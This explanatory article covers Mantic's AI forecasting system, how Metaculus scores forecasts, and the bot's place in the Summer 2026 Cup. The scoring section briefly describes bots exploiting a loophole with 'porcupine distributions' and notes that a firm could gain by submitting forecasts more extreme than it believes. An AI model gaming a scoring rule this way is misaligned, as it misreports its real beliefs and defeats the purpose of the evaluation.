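# Mantic's AI forecasting system in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup

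## Mantic and the Metaculus Cup

Mantic is a London startup that builds an AI system for forecasting world events such as elections, military strikes and company earnings. In the summer of 2026 the system competed in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus in which people and computer programs give probabilities for the same current-affairs questions. Mantic's was one of two AI systems that finished the season ahead of every human entrant, which had never happened in the Cup before.

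That account comes from Mantic itself, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), posted on 24 November. Mantic says the field had more than 600 people but does not say which of the two systems came first. Eclibra's *Мantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), a Russian article whose listed author is an AI agent, names Mantic as the winner over 676 entrants. Eclibra is a weak source for that claim, so it is safer to say that Mantic came first or second.

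### Judgmental forecasting

Judgmental forecasting means using research and reasoning to estimate the probability of events for which there is too little data to rely on a statistical model alone. One example from the summer of 2025 was whether BRICS, the group of emerging economies founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China, would invite a new member at its 17th summit. The 16 earlier summits were far too few to fit a model to, and the group's politics had changed over that time.

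Mantic describes on its home page how its system handled the question. In its written reasoning, the system started from the fact that two of the sixteen BRICS summits since 2009, or one in eight, had produced invitations to full membership, in 2010 and 2023. It then considered that BRICS had just added five members in 2024 and Indonesia in 2025, and that key members, including the host Brazil, had signalled that they wanted to consolidate before growing again. The group had also created a "partner country" status in 2024, which let it build ties with countries without admitting them. The system's forecast stayed at around 20%. The combined forecast of Metaculus users stayed near 70% for much of June, because they took the recent growth as a sign of more to come, and dropped after a commenter found evidence of Brazil's reluctance. The summit invited nobody. Mantic picked this case to advertise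 itself, so it illustrates the system's steps but is poor evidence of how often they work.

For a long time the best forecasters were not the obvious experts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the cold war often disagreed about its course and what would come next. Tetlock then collected numerical forecasts and checked them against events. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011, a small share of Tetlock's volunteers beat the rest year after year, and his team called them superforecasters. Most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. Their advantage came largely from their habits of starting with how often similar things had happened before, looking for evidence against their own view, and revising their forecasts in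 small steps as news came in.

Superforecasters are scarce, and hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Looking up a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, is cheaper but works only for questions of general interest. Mantic estimates that the major markets cover about 1,000 interesting global issues, excluding sport, cryptocurrency and bets on what somebody will say.

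Speed is also the best argument for expecting machines to do well here. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week, and that much of what passes for human judgment is a substitute for analysis people have no time to do. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of Mantic's competitors, and so has an interest in the matter, but concedes that the models' judgment is generally worse than a person's and that they lack the feel people get from experience for how things tend to go. The dispute is over how much that feel matters. By July 2026 the human lead was already in doubt on one standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

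### The parts of a forecasting bot

A language model is the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. The training data contain nothing about events after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model needs recent news to forecast next month's election. In a test on last year's election, it may reproduce a result from its training data instead of forecasting. In the November post at Thinking Machines Lab, Mantic guarded against this by testing a model with a cutoff of 15 September 2026 only on questions with a later forecasting date.

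The model runs within a scaffold, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes as a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start helper agents. For the user, the result feels much like any other AI, but slower and more expensive because it does more work. A bot is a model and scaffold that together submit forecasts in a contest without a person deciding each one. Metaculus enters some bots of its own and names them after their components. For example, "metac-gemini-2-5-pro+asknews" combines Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro with AskNews, a news search service.

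For some years bot builders mostly used general-purpose models without training them further. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, an earlier post, Mantic said the most successful recipe in tournaments to date was an off-the-shelf model with good evidence-gathering. It proposed replacing that model with one fine-tuned for forecasting, meaning an existing model trained further on that single task. By November 2026 Mantic had fine-tuned a small model, Inkling 2 Small, into an agent that it found roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. This agent cannot have played in the Summer Cup, because the season resolved on 5 September, ten days before the model's knowledge cutoff.

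Builders can also combine forecasts from several models, or from several runs of the same model, into an ensemble. The simplest way is to average them. If three runs give 20%, 30% and 55%, the average is 35%, and an unusual mistake in one run affects the result less than if that run were used alone. Mantic used an ensemble of leading models when training its November agent, to produce reference forecasts for judging the agent's own.

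### The company

Toby Shevlane and Ben Day founded Mantic in London in 2024. Shevlane, the chief executive, completed an Oxford doctorate on how to govern the release of language models, then spent two and a half years at Google DeepMind. There, Shevlane co-led a team that designed experiments to test the Gemini models' dual-use capabilities, which can serve harmful as well as useful ends. According to Eclibra, the idea for Mantic came from this job, in which Shevlane needed probabilities for world events relevant to AI development. Day, the chief technology officer, has a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and previously headed research at Foresight Data Machines, which developed AI for steel production.

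Before the Summer 2026 result, Mantic listed eight other staff on its home page, seven of them in technical roles. Two have doctorates in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. Others had worked at Goldman Sachs, the Bank of England and the trading firm Citadel, experience that fits the customers Mantic is seeking.

Mantic publicly announced itself in August 2025. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported that it had raised $4m in a pre-seed round, the earliest stage of outside investment. The London venture fund Episode 1 led the round. Other investors included the US trading firm DRW and individual researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

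According to Eclibra, a much larger seed round of $25m followed on 18 September 2026, less than two weeks after the Cup resolved. Radical Ventures reportedly led the round, and Microsoft's venture fund M12, Thinking Machines Lab, Balderton Capital and DRW also invested. The sum and the list of investors come from that one article and deserve some caution. Thinking Machines Lab is the AI company that publishes Mantic's guest posts, and it also supplies Tinker, the service on which Mantic trains its models. Both firms therefore benefit when the posts impress readers, which matters when judging Mantic's technical claims.

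Mantic sells a forecasting service that scans for emerging issues a client cares about, gives probabilities with reasons and references, and updates them as news arrives. It focuses on events between a week and a year away in geopolitics, business, policy, technology and culture. UKTN's *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth* (2025), which places the firm in Camden, reports that Mantic's sample query at launch was whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027. A shipping company, an oil trader and a foreign ministry could all use the answer. Mantic's home page addresses similar buyers, listing executives, traders, investors, researchers, corporate strategists, risk teams and policymakers, but it names no clients.

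One outside group that has publicly used Mantic's forecasts is Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. It publishes AI forecasts beside those of experts and of the Metaculus community. Mantic, Preseen and another startup, FutureSearch, each supplied forecasts with written reasoning for its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

Mantic's larger commercial hope is to produce forecasts in very large numbers. As a demonstration, its November agent forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios. It made each forecast twice, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it does not, for a total of 100,000 forecasts, far more than any human team could make. Nobody can check them yet, and at most one forecast in each pair can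 ever be checked, because the scenario will either happen or not.

### The Cup

Metaculus, a public benefit corporation (a company with a declared social purpose besides profit), runs the Cup in Spring, Summer and Fall seasons. Metaculus (2026) lists the Fall 2026 season as running from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, with new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. Alexander puts the number of questions in a season at about fifty, while Eclibra gives about sixty for Summer 2026. For a startup raising millions, a public ranking against people matters more than the prize money, and Mantic's home page advertised its fourth place in Fall 2025.

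Some questions ask for the probability that an event will happen by a deadline. Others ask for a number, and the forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible values. For example, when Taiwan voted in July 2025 on whether to recall a group of opposition legislators, a question in one of the tournaments Mantic entered asked how many would lose their seats. The Metaculus community's median estimate was about seven. Mantic's was four, and it gave a 10% chance to the actual outcome, which was that none of them did.

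The Summer 2026 season covered a wide range of topics. The recent Cup questions that de Neufville mentioned that August included one on the results of Ethiopia's election and another on the Pope's travel schedule. Preseen's agent worked through Amharic result tables in PDFs from the national election board for the Ethiopian question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for the papal one. The journalist Dylan Matthews was a guest forecaster that season, and Metaculus (2026) posted a question on whether the community would beat him.

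Anyone may enter, and the field is less formidable than its size suggests. Eclibra's headline turns all 676 entrants into superforecasters, while its text describes them, more plausibly, as people who included some professionals. Most entrants in a Cup answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the figures for three earlier seasons:

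| Season | Entrants in the ranking | Forecast more than 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 |

If Summer 2026 was similar, Mantic had a few dozen serious rivals. Some of them are very good. Metaculus selects Pro forecasters for their track records and pays them, and by Mantic's count, six of them finished behind it in Fall 2025.

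Metaculus compares Pros and bots more directly in FutureEval, a separate series of tournaments it runs for bots. The summer 2026 result there slightly favored the Pros instead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within the range of chance.

A bot has a practical advantage in the Cup because it can keep updating its forecasts as news comes in. People can revise their forecasts too, but few with jobs will revisit fifty questions every morning. On a 2025 Cup question about how much solar capacity China would install in July, Mantic's system produced a new forecast every day.

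## How the Cup scores a forecast

A forecast on Metaculus gains or loses points for as long as it stands, and the points depend on what everyone else forecast. New daily forecasts, like Mantic's on the solar question, help only because of this scoring method. The entrant with the most points at the end of the season comes first.

### The log score

All Metaculus scores start from the log score. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, then

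log score = ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. On a yes-or-no question, certainty in the right answer earns 0 and anything less earns a negative number. A forecaster who says 80% gets ln(0.8) = −0.22 if the event happens. If it does not, the forecaster had left only 20% for that outcome and gets ln(0.2) = −1.61.

The log score gives forecasters a reason to report their honest probability. A simpler score, under which an 80% forecast earns 0.8 points when it comes true, would reward exaggeration, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with the roll of a die. The probability of a six is 17%, but under the simpler score a forecast of 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80. Under the log score, the 17% forecast averages −0.45, better than 5% (−0.54) or 30% (−0.51).

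Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by stating exactly what they believe. A little calculus shows why the log score qualifies. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is b but submits q. The expected score is

b × ln(q) + (1 − b) × ln(1 − q)

and its slope as q changes is b/q − (1 − b)/(1 − q). The slope is positive while q is below b, zero when q equals b, and negative above that, so the expected score peaks at the honest answer.

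Because negative numbers are awkward to read, Metaculus also rescales the log score into a baseline score, on which an even guess earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. For a yes-or-no question the formula is

baseline score = 100 × (ln(p) − ln(0.5)) / ln(2)

Many researchers prefer the Brier score, and some train forecasting models on it:

Brier score = (q − o)²

Here q is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The Brier score is also proper. The table compares four possible submissions by a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely. The baseline figures come from Metaculus, and the Brier figures are calculated from the formula.

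| Forecast submitted | Baseline if it happens | Baseline if it does not | Expected baseline | Expected Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +48 | −74 | +24 | 0.170 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 | 0.160 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +21 | 0.170 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 | 0.196 |

Both scores favor 80%, but the log score penalizes extreme mistakes much more. If an event doesn't happen, raising its forecast from 99% to 99.9% increases the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, but lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. The log score could fall without limit if Metaculus did not restrict forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Metaculus chose log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters.

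On questions that ask for a number, the forecaster submits a probability curve, and Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to it to prevent extreme scores. Only the curve's height at the true value counts, and it takes the place of p. *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of two people who assign the same probability to the actual number of goals in a football match. They get the same log score, even if one of them also gives weight to wildly different results. So on the Taiwan recall question, Mantic's points came from the 10% it put on zero. Its median of four was closer to the true value than the community's seven, but that earned it nothing.

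This method has a loophole when the answer must be a whole number. A bot can raise its score without knowing any more about the answer by putting a narrow spike on every whole number and nothing in between. It can do this because it submits its curve through a programming interface, while people have to draw theirs by clicking on a screen. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution". When it discovers the problem, it converts the question to a format that scores the probability of each separate value.

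### The peer score

The Cup ranks entrants by peer score, which measures a forecaster against everyone else on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

Suppose one forecaster says 80% and two others say 50% and 60%.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Log score of the 80% forecaster | ln(0.8) = −0.223 | ln(0.2) = −1.609 |
| Log score of the 50% forecaster | ln(0.5) = −0.693 | ln(0.5) = −0.693 |
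| Log score of the 60% forecaster | ln(0.6) = −0.511 | ln(0.4) = −0.916 |
| Average of the 50% and 60% forecasters | −0.602 | −0.805 |
| Peer score of the 80% forecaster | 100 × (−0.223 + 0.602) = +38 | 100 × (−1.609 + 0.805) = −80 |

The bolder forecaster can lose about twice as much as they can gain, so they have to be right 68% of the time to break even. The forecast earns about 14 points on average if the correct probability is 80%, and loses about 9 if it is 60%.

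Exaggerating more lowers the expected score further. If the same forecaster had believed 80% but submitted 95%, they would have gained 55 points if the event happened and lost 219 if it didn't. Their expected score would have been roughly zero, erasing the advantage of knowing more than the other two. Forecasters still get the best expected peer score by submitting the probability they believe, because their own forecast doesn't affect the others' average.

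Peer scores on a question add up to zero. In the example, if the event happens, the other two get about −33 and −5. The scale runs from −691 to +691 on yes-or-no questions, but real scores are usually much closer to zero. Metaculus reports an average of 14.8 for its community prediction, which it describes as a very good score against the site's users.

### From one forecast to a season's total

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score on each question over the whole time the question is scheduled to be open. In its example, which uses baseline scores, a question is open for five days and the event happens. A forecaster makes no forecast on day one, says 40% on day two, raises it to 70% on day three, leaves it there on day four, and raises it to 80% on day five. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. The real calculation uses exact timestamps, so it weights each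 forecast by how long it stood rather than by whole days.

Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster has a forecast standing, here 80%. Until March 2024, Metaculus calculated tournament prizes by multiplying an accuracy term by coverage. Under the current rules, forecasters score zero while they have no forecast standing, so one who would have earned +20 over a full month but joins halfway through gets about +10. Forecasters may also withdraw a forecast and score zero until they submit another, but they keep any points already gained or lost.

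Forecasters also score zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date, which often disappoints people who were right. The 2024 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why with the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing a job at this week's performance review and, failing that, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Without the zeros, Alex could expect +36 for forecasting honestly but +68 for claiming 99% this week, because an early firing would end the question before Alex made any other forecast. With the zeros, Alex could expect +56 for the honest forecast and +48 for claiming 99%.

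An entrant's season total is the sum of their peer scores, and skipped questions add nothing. Metaculus can give closely related questions less weight, but it said in 2025 that every question in the Quarterly Cup, the contest's predecessor, counted in full. Metaculus adds scores instead of averaging them so that nobody can win by getting lucky on a handful of questions. In its bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, two bots had average scores high enough for the top five but finished 22nd and 24th because they had answered too few questions.

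Prize money is proportional to the square of an entrant's total points, so an entrant with twice the points gets four times the money. In a 2024 bot tournament, for example, Metaculus paid $4,477 for 3,833 points and $1,326 for 2,087. Entrants with negative totals get nothing, and Metaculus redistributes prizes below $50 to higher scorers. When Metaculus launched the Cup series, it split the $5,000 between forecasts and comments. The ten comment prizes it listed add up to $1,500, which leaves $3,500 for forecasts.

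Metaculus calls this system "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. That condition matters for anyone who cares only about winning. A company that wants to advertise first place loses little by finishing 200th instead of 20th, so it might gain from making forecasts somewhat more extreme than its actual beliefs.

### Seeing the community prediction

Metaculus hides the community prediction "for a while" after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones. It stays hidden longer on many tournament questions to stop entrants from copying the crowd, though the length varies. Entrants may use the prediction once it is public, and a 2025 version of the Cup's page advised them to check the community's forecasts and comments for insight.

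Copying the community prediction would be a decent strategy if Metaculus didn't hide it at first. The prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it beats most of the individuals who contribute to it. Metaculus can also make the hidden period count for more of a question's coverage. If that period carries half the weight, an entrant who waits until the prediction is revealed can reach at most 50% coverage, however short the wait. By default, the community prediction excludes bots' forecasts, so a bot that consults it is drawing on human judgment.

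FutureEval is stricter on this point. In its Spring 2026 tournament, bots had 90 minutes to answer each question and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus scored only the forecast in place when the question closed, so updating for weeks brought no advantage.

### Bots' ranks and prizes

Bots appear on the same Cup leaderboard as people, as shown in the 20 August 2026 leaderboard that de Neufville reproduced. Before the summer season, Metaculus told bot builders that the Cup was a good place to measure themselves against people, but that bots were not eligible for its prize money. This follows the general competition rules of Metaculus (2025), which bar bots from prizes unless a particular contest allows them. Two years earlier, the contest kept bots separate from people by having the bots forecast on copies of the questions (Metaculus, *Q3 2024 Quarterly Cup*).

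The same rules let people use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding, so human forecasters on the leaderboard may have used AI.

### What comes cheaply to a bot

The scoring system favors entrants who answer every question, start early and update often. Answering everything is easy for a bot but takes up a person's evenings. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the spending of the top 15 prize-winning bots in FutureEval's Fall 2025 tournament at about $1.40 per question, which would be less than $80 for a Cup of 55 questions.

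Starting early is easy for both people and programs, at least on the regular questions. According to its launch announcement, Metaculus posts an average of four questions each Friday and opens them three days later, which gives everyone a weekend to prepare. Questions about breaking news can appear at any time, and a program that checks the site every hour will find them sooner than someone who can't check that often because of work.

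The bot saves the most effort on updating forecasts. On a 20-day question, for example, news at the end of day ten might raise the sensible forecast from 40% to 90%. If the event then happens, an entrant who reacts five days late loses 81 points for each of those days, or about 20 points when averaged over the whole question. That is more than the community prediction's usual lead over the average forecaster. At $1.40 a forecast, running a bot daily on 55 questions for a month each would cost about $2,300, a small sum for a startup.

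Producing good probabilities is no easier for a bot, and running unattended has its own risks. The builder of nostreambot, a leading open-source entrant in the bot tournaments, calculated that it lost 80 points on one question because of a mix-up over units and about 150 points because it missed ten questions.

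## Where Mantic finished

Mantic finished the Summer 2026 Cup in first or second place. Sixteen days before the season resolved, it was fifth, and it passed at least two people after that.

### The standings on 20 August

De Neufville reproduced the top of the leaderboard as it stood on 20 August 2026:

| Place | Entrant | Type | Points | Lead over Mantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 | 127.6 |
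| 2 | benshindel | Person | 620.6 | 87.5 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 | 54.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 | – |

Bots took five of the top ten places, so two more bots and three people finished sixth through tenth. De Neufville does not name them.

Each total is a sum of peer scores, so small differences on many questions can add up to gaps of this size. Two entrants on the same question are scored against almost the same average, so the gap between their peer scores is close to 100 times the difference between their log scores. If forty questions had resolved by 20 August, for example, Mantic's deficit of 127.6 points would come to about 3.2 points per question, roughly the difference between forecasting 80% and 83% on an event that happens.

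### First or second

The Economist reported the first AI win in mid-September, less than two weeks after the season resolved. Two later accounts deal with Mantic's own place:

| | Eclibra, 23 October | Mantic, 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Place | First | Ahead of every human, as was one other AI |
| Field | 676 people | More than 600 human forecasters |
| Questions | About 60 | Not given |
| Final score | Not given | Not given |

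Both accounts are right if Mantic came first and the other AI second, but Eclibra is wrong if the other AI came first. That is a real possibility given how Mantic described the result. Mantic would have had every reason to announce an outright win, and it does not usually hide its placings, having promoted a fourth place on its home page. Yet in the November post at Thinking Machines Lab, it gave the Summer Cup one sentence and shared the credit with a rival it did not name.

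Eclibra quotes a Reuters interview with Shevlane, so its claim that Mantic won may come from a more reliable source. But Eclibra also wrongly called the 676 entrants superforecasters, and it could have been just as careless in reporting "an AI won" as "Mantic won".

The August scores also make second place slightly more likely. Laertes was the only bot ahead of every person at that point, so it is the most likely candidate for the other AI. Mantic had to gain 87.5 points on benshindel to beat every person. To pass laertes as well, it needed another 40 if laertes and benshindel did equally well from then on. If the remaining questions suited bots, laertes would have gained from them too, and Mantic would have needed more. The other AI could also have been cassi, but cassi was 64 points behind benshindel at that point.

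The number 676 almost certainly refers to all the entrants, because professionals are a tiny part of a Cup field. In Fall 2025, Mantic came fourth in a field of 539 and counted six Pro forecasters behind it. At most three more can have been ahead of it, so by that count the field contained no more than nine Pros. The 676 may also include bots. Mantic described the whole Fall 2025 field as "human forecasters" on its home page, although the leaderboard ranks bots and people together.

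### The last sixteen days

Neither Mantic nor Eclibra says which questions changed the order after 20 August, but the scoring rules and the previous summer's questions suggest how it could have happened.

A question's score is averaged over its whole lifetime and counts only once the outcome is known. Points that reached the leaderboard in early September could therefore have come largely from forecasts made in July, so Mantic's late rise doesn't necessarily mean that it forecast better in late August than before.

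Many Cup questions also have deadlines near the end of the season. In Summer 2025, entrants had to forecast whether Thailand would have a military coup before September and whether Israel would strike the Iranian military again before then, according to *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). Questions like these resolve early only if the event happens. Otherwise they stay open until the deadline, so a batch of them can resolve as no in the last days of a season.

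Forecasters earn small but steady gains on such questions by giving unlikely events a suitably low probability. If the event does not happen, an entrant who forecasts 2% throughout scores about 8.5 points more than one who forecasts 10%. Gaining that much on ten questions would have brought Mantic 85 points closer to benshindel, almost enough to tie.

One surprising outcome could have had as large an effect. If Mantic had forecast 72% and benshindel 30% for an event that happened, Mantic would have gained about 88 points on benshindel. The people ahead of Mantic may also have lost points through their own mistakes. Someone who says 90% when everyone else says 60% loses 139 points if the event does not happen, and a loss that large would have put benshindel well below Mantic's August score.

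Mantic also had to pass Hippopotamus_bartholomeus and stay ahead of the three people in the lower half of the top ten. Modest gains on many questions would explain this more easily than one lucky call, because they would have moved Mantic up against all these competitors at once. This is a guess, since the scores for each question are not available.

### Mantic's record by season

Before Mantic entered, the best-placed bot was one that Metaculus had built from a version of its own template for bot builders. It used OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before answering). In the first quarter of 2025, when the contest was still called the Quarterly Cup, the bot came 25th of 617 entrants, according to Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results: Human Pros Crush Bots*. Metaculus warned that finishing in the top 5% did not necessarily make the bot a better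 forecaster than 95% of the entrants.

| Season | Entrants | Mantic | Another bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 617 | Had not entered | Metaculus's o1 bot, 25th |
| Summer 2025 | 549 | 8th | Metaculus's Gemini 2.5 Pro bot, 37th |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 4th | – |
| Spring 2026 | 1,283 | 4th at best | Preseen's bot, 3rd |
| Summer 2026 | 676 | 1st or 2nd | One other AI, 1st or 2nd |

Sources differ slightly on the number of entrants in some tournaments. For instance, *AI forecasting in 2026* gives 551 for Summer 2025. The differences are too small to affect how good any of these placings look.

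Mantic's eighth place in Summer 2025 was the first top-ten finish by a bot, according to a passage from TIME magazine in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Shevlane called it "actually kind of mind-blowing". In the same season, Metaculus's bot with Gemini 2.5 Pro and AskNews came 37th. It also ranked 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so most of the regular forecasters beat it. Mantic finished 29 places higher even though both bots could answer every question without getting tired, so willingness to answer everything cannot by itself explain Mantic's result.

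Mantic said that in Fall 2025 it broke its own record for the highest score by an AI in the Cup. Preseen overtook it the following spring. Alexander reports that people took the top two places in Spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third, so Mantic placed fourth at best, if it competed at all. Mantic's known results are 8th, 4th and then 1st or 2nd, but its Spring 2026 result is missing, so they do not establish steady improvement.

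Mantic has also competed in Metaculus's Market Pulse Challenge, a series about company earnings, share returns and bond yields. It did less well there, finishing 17th of 147 entrants in the last quarter of 2025, ahead of two Pros. Mantic says this was the highest score an AI had ever achieved in the series and more than double the next-best AI's.

Two quarters later, Preseen's bot won Market Pulse outright. South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, says this was the first time a bot beat human forecasters to win any Metaculus tournament. If so, Summer 2026 was the first AI win in the Cup but not the first on Metaculus. The Cup is harder to dismiss as a specialist contest because its questions cover a wide range of world affairs, while Market Pulse covers only companies and markets.

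### Earlier expectations

Few people had expected an AI to win so soon. The Cup's entrants forecast as a hobby or for a living, and many had competed against bots before. They predicted that the best bot in Summer 2025 would reach 40% of the top human forecasters' score, but Mantic reached more than 80%.

The last two weeks of the 2026 season mattered a lot. On 20 August, Mantic had 86% of the points of the best-placed person, so it was not clearly closer to the top people than a year before. This comparison is rough because the 2025 figure measures Mantic against a group of top forecasters, not one person. On the same date, laertes already had 106% of the best-placed person's points.

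Metaculus's chief executive expected AI to match the top human forecasters by 2029. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that the election forecaster Nate Silver thought this would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would take one or two. Superforecasters were still ahead at the time on the researchers' own benchmark, ForecastBench, with an average Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

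Cowen's estimate has held up far better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced likely parity in July 2026, and the Cup result followed in September. If those results can be taken at face value, even Cowen was slightly too cautious. They do not settle the question, because "matching the top forecasters" can mean several things. In FutureEval that summer, Wilson found that four of the ten Pros ranked above every bot.

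De Neufville had also been sceptical, writing in 2025 that the best language models still could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville doubted that the models were the right tool, because they did not seem good at producing new insights near the limits of human knowledge. A year later, de Neufville withdrew that objection because models had since solved important open problems in mathematics. Although bots were in five of the top ten places, de Neufville still compared the tournaments to exhibition matches and did not call the bots equal to people.

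In July 2026, Alexander judged people and AIs to be in a "statistical dead heat", given how much luck each contest involves. A few top superforecasters told Alexander they were no longer confident of beating the bots. After the Cup, Alexander judged general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which lack the specialist firms' scaffolds, to be only about six months behind the specialists. In November, Alexander predicted that these models would match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

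## Gathering evidence for a question

Mantic's system does more research before forecasting than Metaculus's own bots, which usually run one internet search, pass the results to a language model and ask it for a forecast. Mantic's March 2026 post at Thinking Machines Lab describes a research phase, in which search agents collect evidence, and a prediction phase, in which another model turns the evidence into a probability.

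### From question to prompt

According to Eclibra, Mantic's system splits each question into smaller tasks and sets several research agents to work on them at the same time. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next step, such as running another search or opening a page. Eclibra is the only source for the splitting, but an example from Mantic is consistent with it. To forecast whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, the agents look for news of a military buildup in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and information on the Venezuelan economy, tasks that separate agents could easily handle in parallel.

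Mantic calls its evidence gathering "deep research", a common name for a process in which an agent uses what it finds to decide what to look for next. The simpler alternative is to run one batch of searches and use whatever comes back. For a question about Venezuela, a single batch of searches would turn up the American warships. An agent that then read about strikes on boats could check whether anyone was threatening strikes on land. Mantic's home page, *The world's most accurate AI predictions*, quotes the system's reasoning on this question, which covered the warships, more than 20 strikes on vessels and Trump's statement that strikes on Venezuelan soil were "imminent".

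The system then summarises the research into a prompt for the prediction model. Mantic has not published this prompt, but Metaculus has published the one its own bots use. The Metaculus prompt contains the question, some background, the exact conditions for a yes, many paragraphs of news summary and today's date.

With a fixed prompt, the prediction model cannot search for an important detail that the summary leaves out. But the builder can do the research once and reuse it many times, as Mantic did when it trained its prediction model on stored prompts. The agent that Mantic presented in November 2026 researches and predicts in a single run.

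Neither post describes the exact system that competed in Summer 2026, because the March post came out before the season and the November agent came after it. Eclibra's October article still describes research agents feeding their findings into one probability, so the two-phase design probably remained in use over the summer. The posts also don't specify how many agents work on a question, which model runs them, how long they search, whether they read the comments on Metaculus, or who supplies their news.

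### Known sources

The reasoning on Mantic's home page and the November post at Thinking Machines Lab reveal some of the material the system has used:

| Source | Known use | Version |
|---|---|---|
| News | Military buildup near Venezuela | 2025 tournament system |
| Official statistics | UK payroll figures, and the statistics office's warning that they were unusually uncertain | 2025 tournament system |
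| Company filings | Meta's expected tax rate | 2025 tournament system |
| Company statements | Revolut's finance chief on the timing of its licence | 2025 tournament system |
| Bank research | ING's analysis of how payroll figures get revised | 2025 tournament system |
| Historical records | BRICS invitations, Taiwanese recall votes, public appearances by Iran's supreme leader | 2025 tournament system |
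| Mantic's own dated databases | News, Wikipedia and economic time series | November 2026 agent |

The 2025 entries show which facts reached the model, but not how the system found them. For example, the system cited "company filings" for Meta's tax rate, but an agent may have read about the filings in a news article.

### The BRICS and Revolut questions

Mantic says that its automated research on the BRICS question found the evidence of Brazil's reluctance before a commenter posted it, and that this helped keep its forecast near 20% while the community's was near 70%.

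Nobody received an invitation, so for each day that the gap lasted, Mantic's forecast earned 100 × (ln(0.8) − ln(0.3)), or about 98 points, more than a forecast matching the community's. If the gap had lasted for half of the question's lifetime, it would have added about 49 points to the final score. This kind of advantage shrinks once somebody posts the evidence publicly.

The second case was whether the British financial company Revolut would have the restrictions on its UK banking licence lifted before 26 July 2025. Revolut had received a provisional licence in July 2024 and entered a "mobilisation" stage expected to take up to 12 months. In mid-May, Mantic and the community both put the probability at around 65%. Mantic's system had looked up two earlier challenger banks, Monzo and Starling, and found that both had completed the stage in 12 months.

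By mid-June, Mantic had fallen to 5%, while the community was still at 52%. The system now gave the earlier banks less weight because Revolut was larger and more complex and had a history of compliance problems. It also cited Revolut's finance chief, who expected approval "later this year", which suggested a date after July. Revolut did not get the approval in time. At those forecasts, Mantic's score for each day was about 68 points higher than the community's.

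The finance chief made that statement in April, a month before Mantic's forecast of 65%. Either the agents missed it at first or the prediction model gave it too little weight. Repeating the research gave the system a chance to correct the mistake, whereas a bot that forecast once in May would have stayed at 65%. The drop to 5% was also risky, because Mantic would have lost about 234 points a day relative to the community if the regulator had approved Revolut in time.

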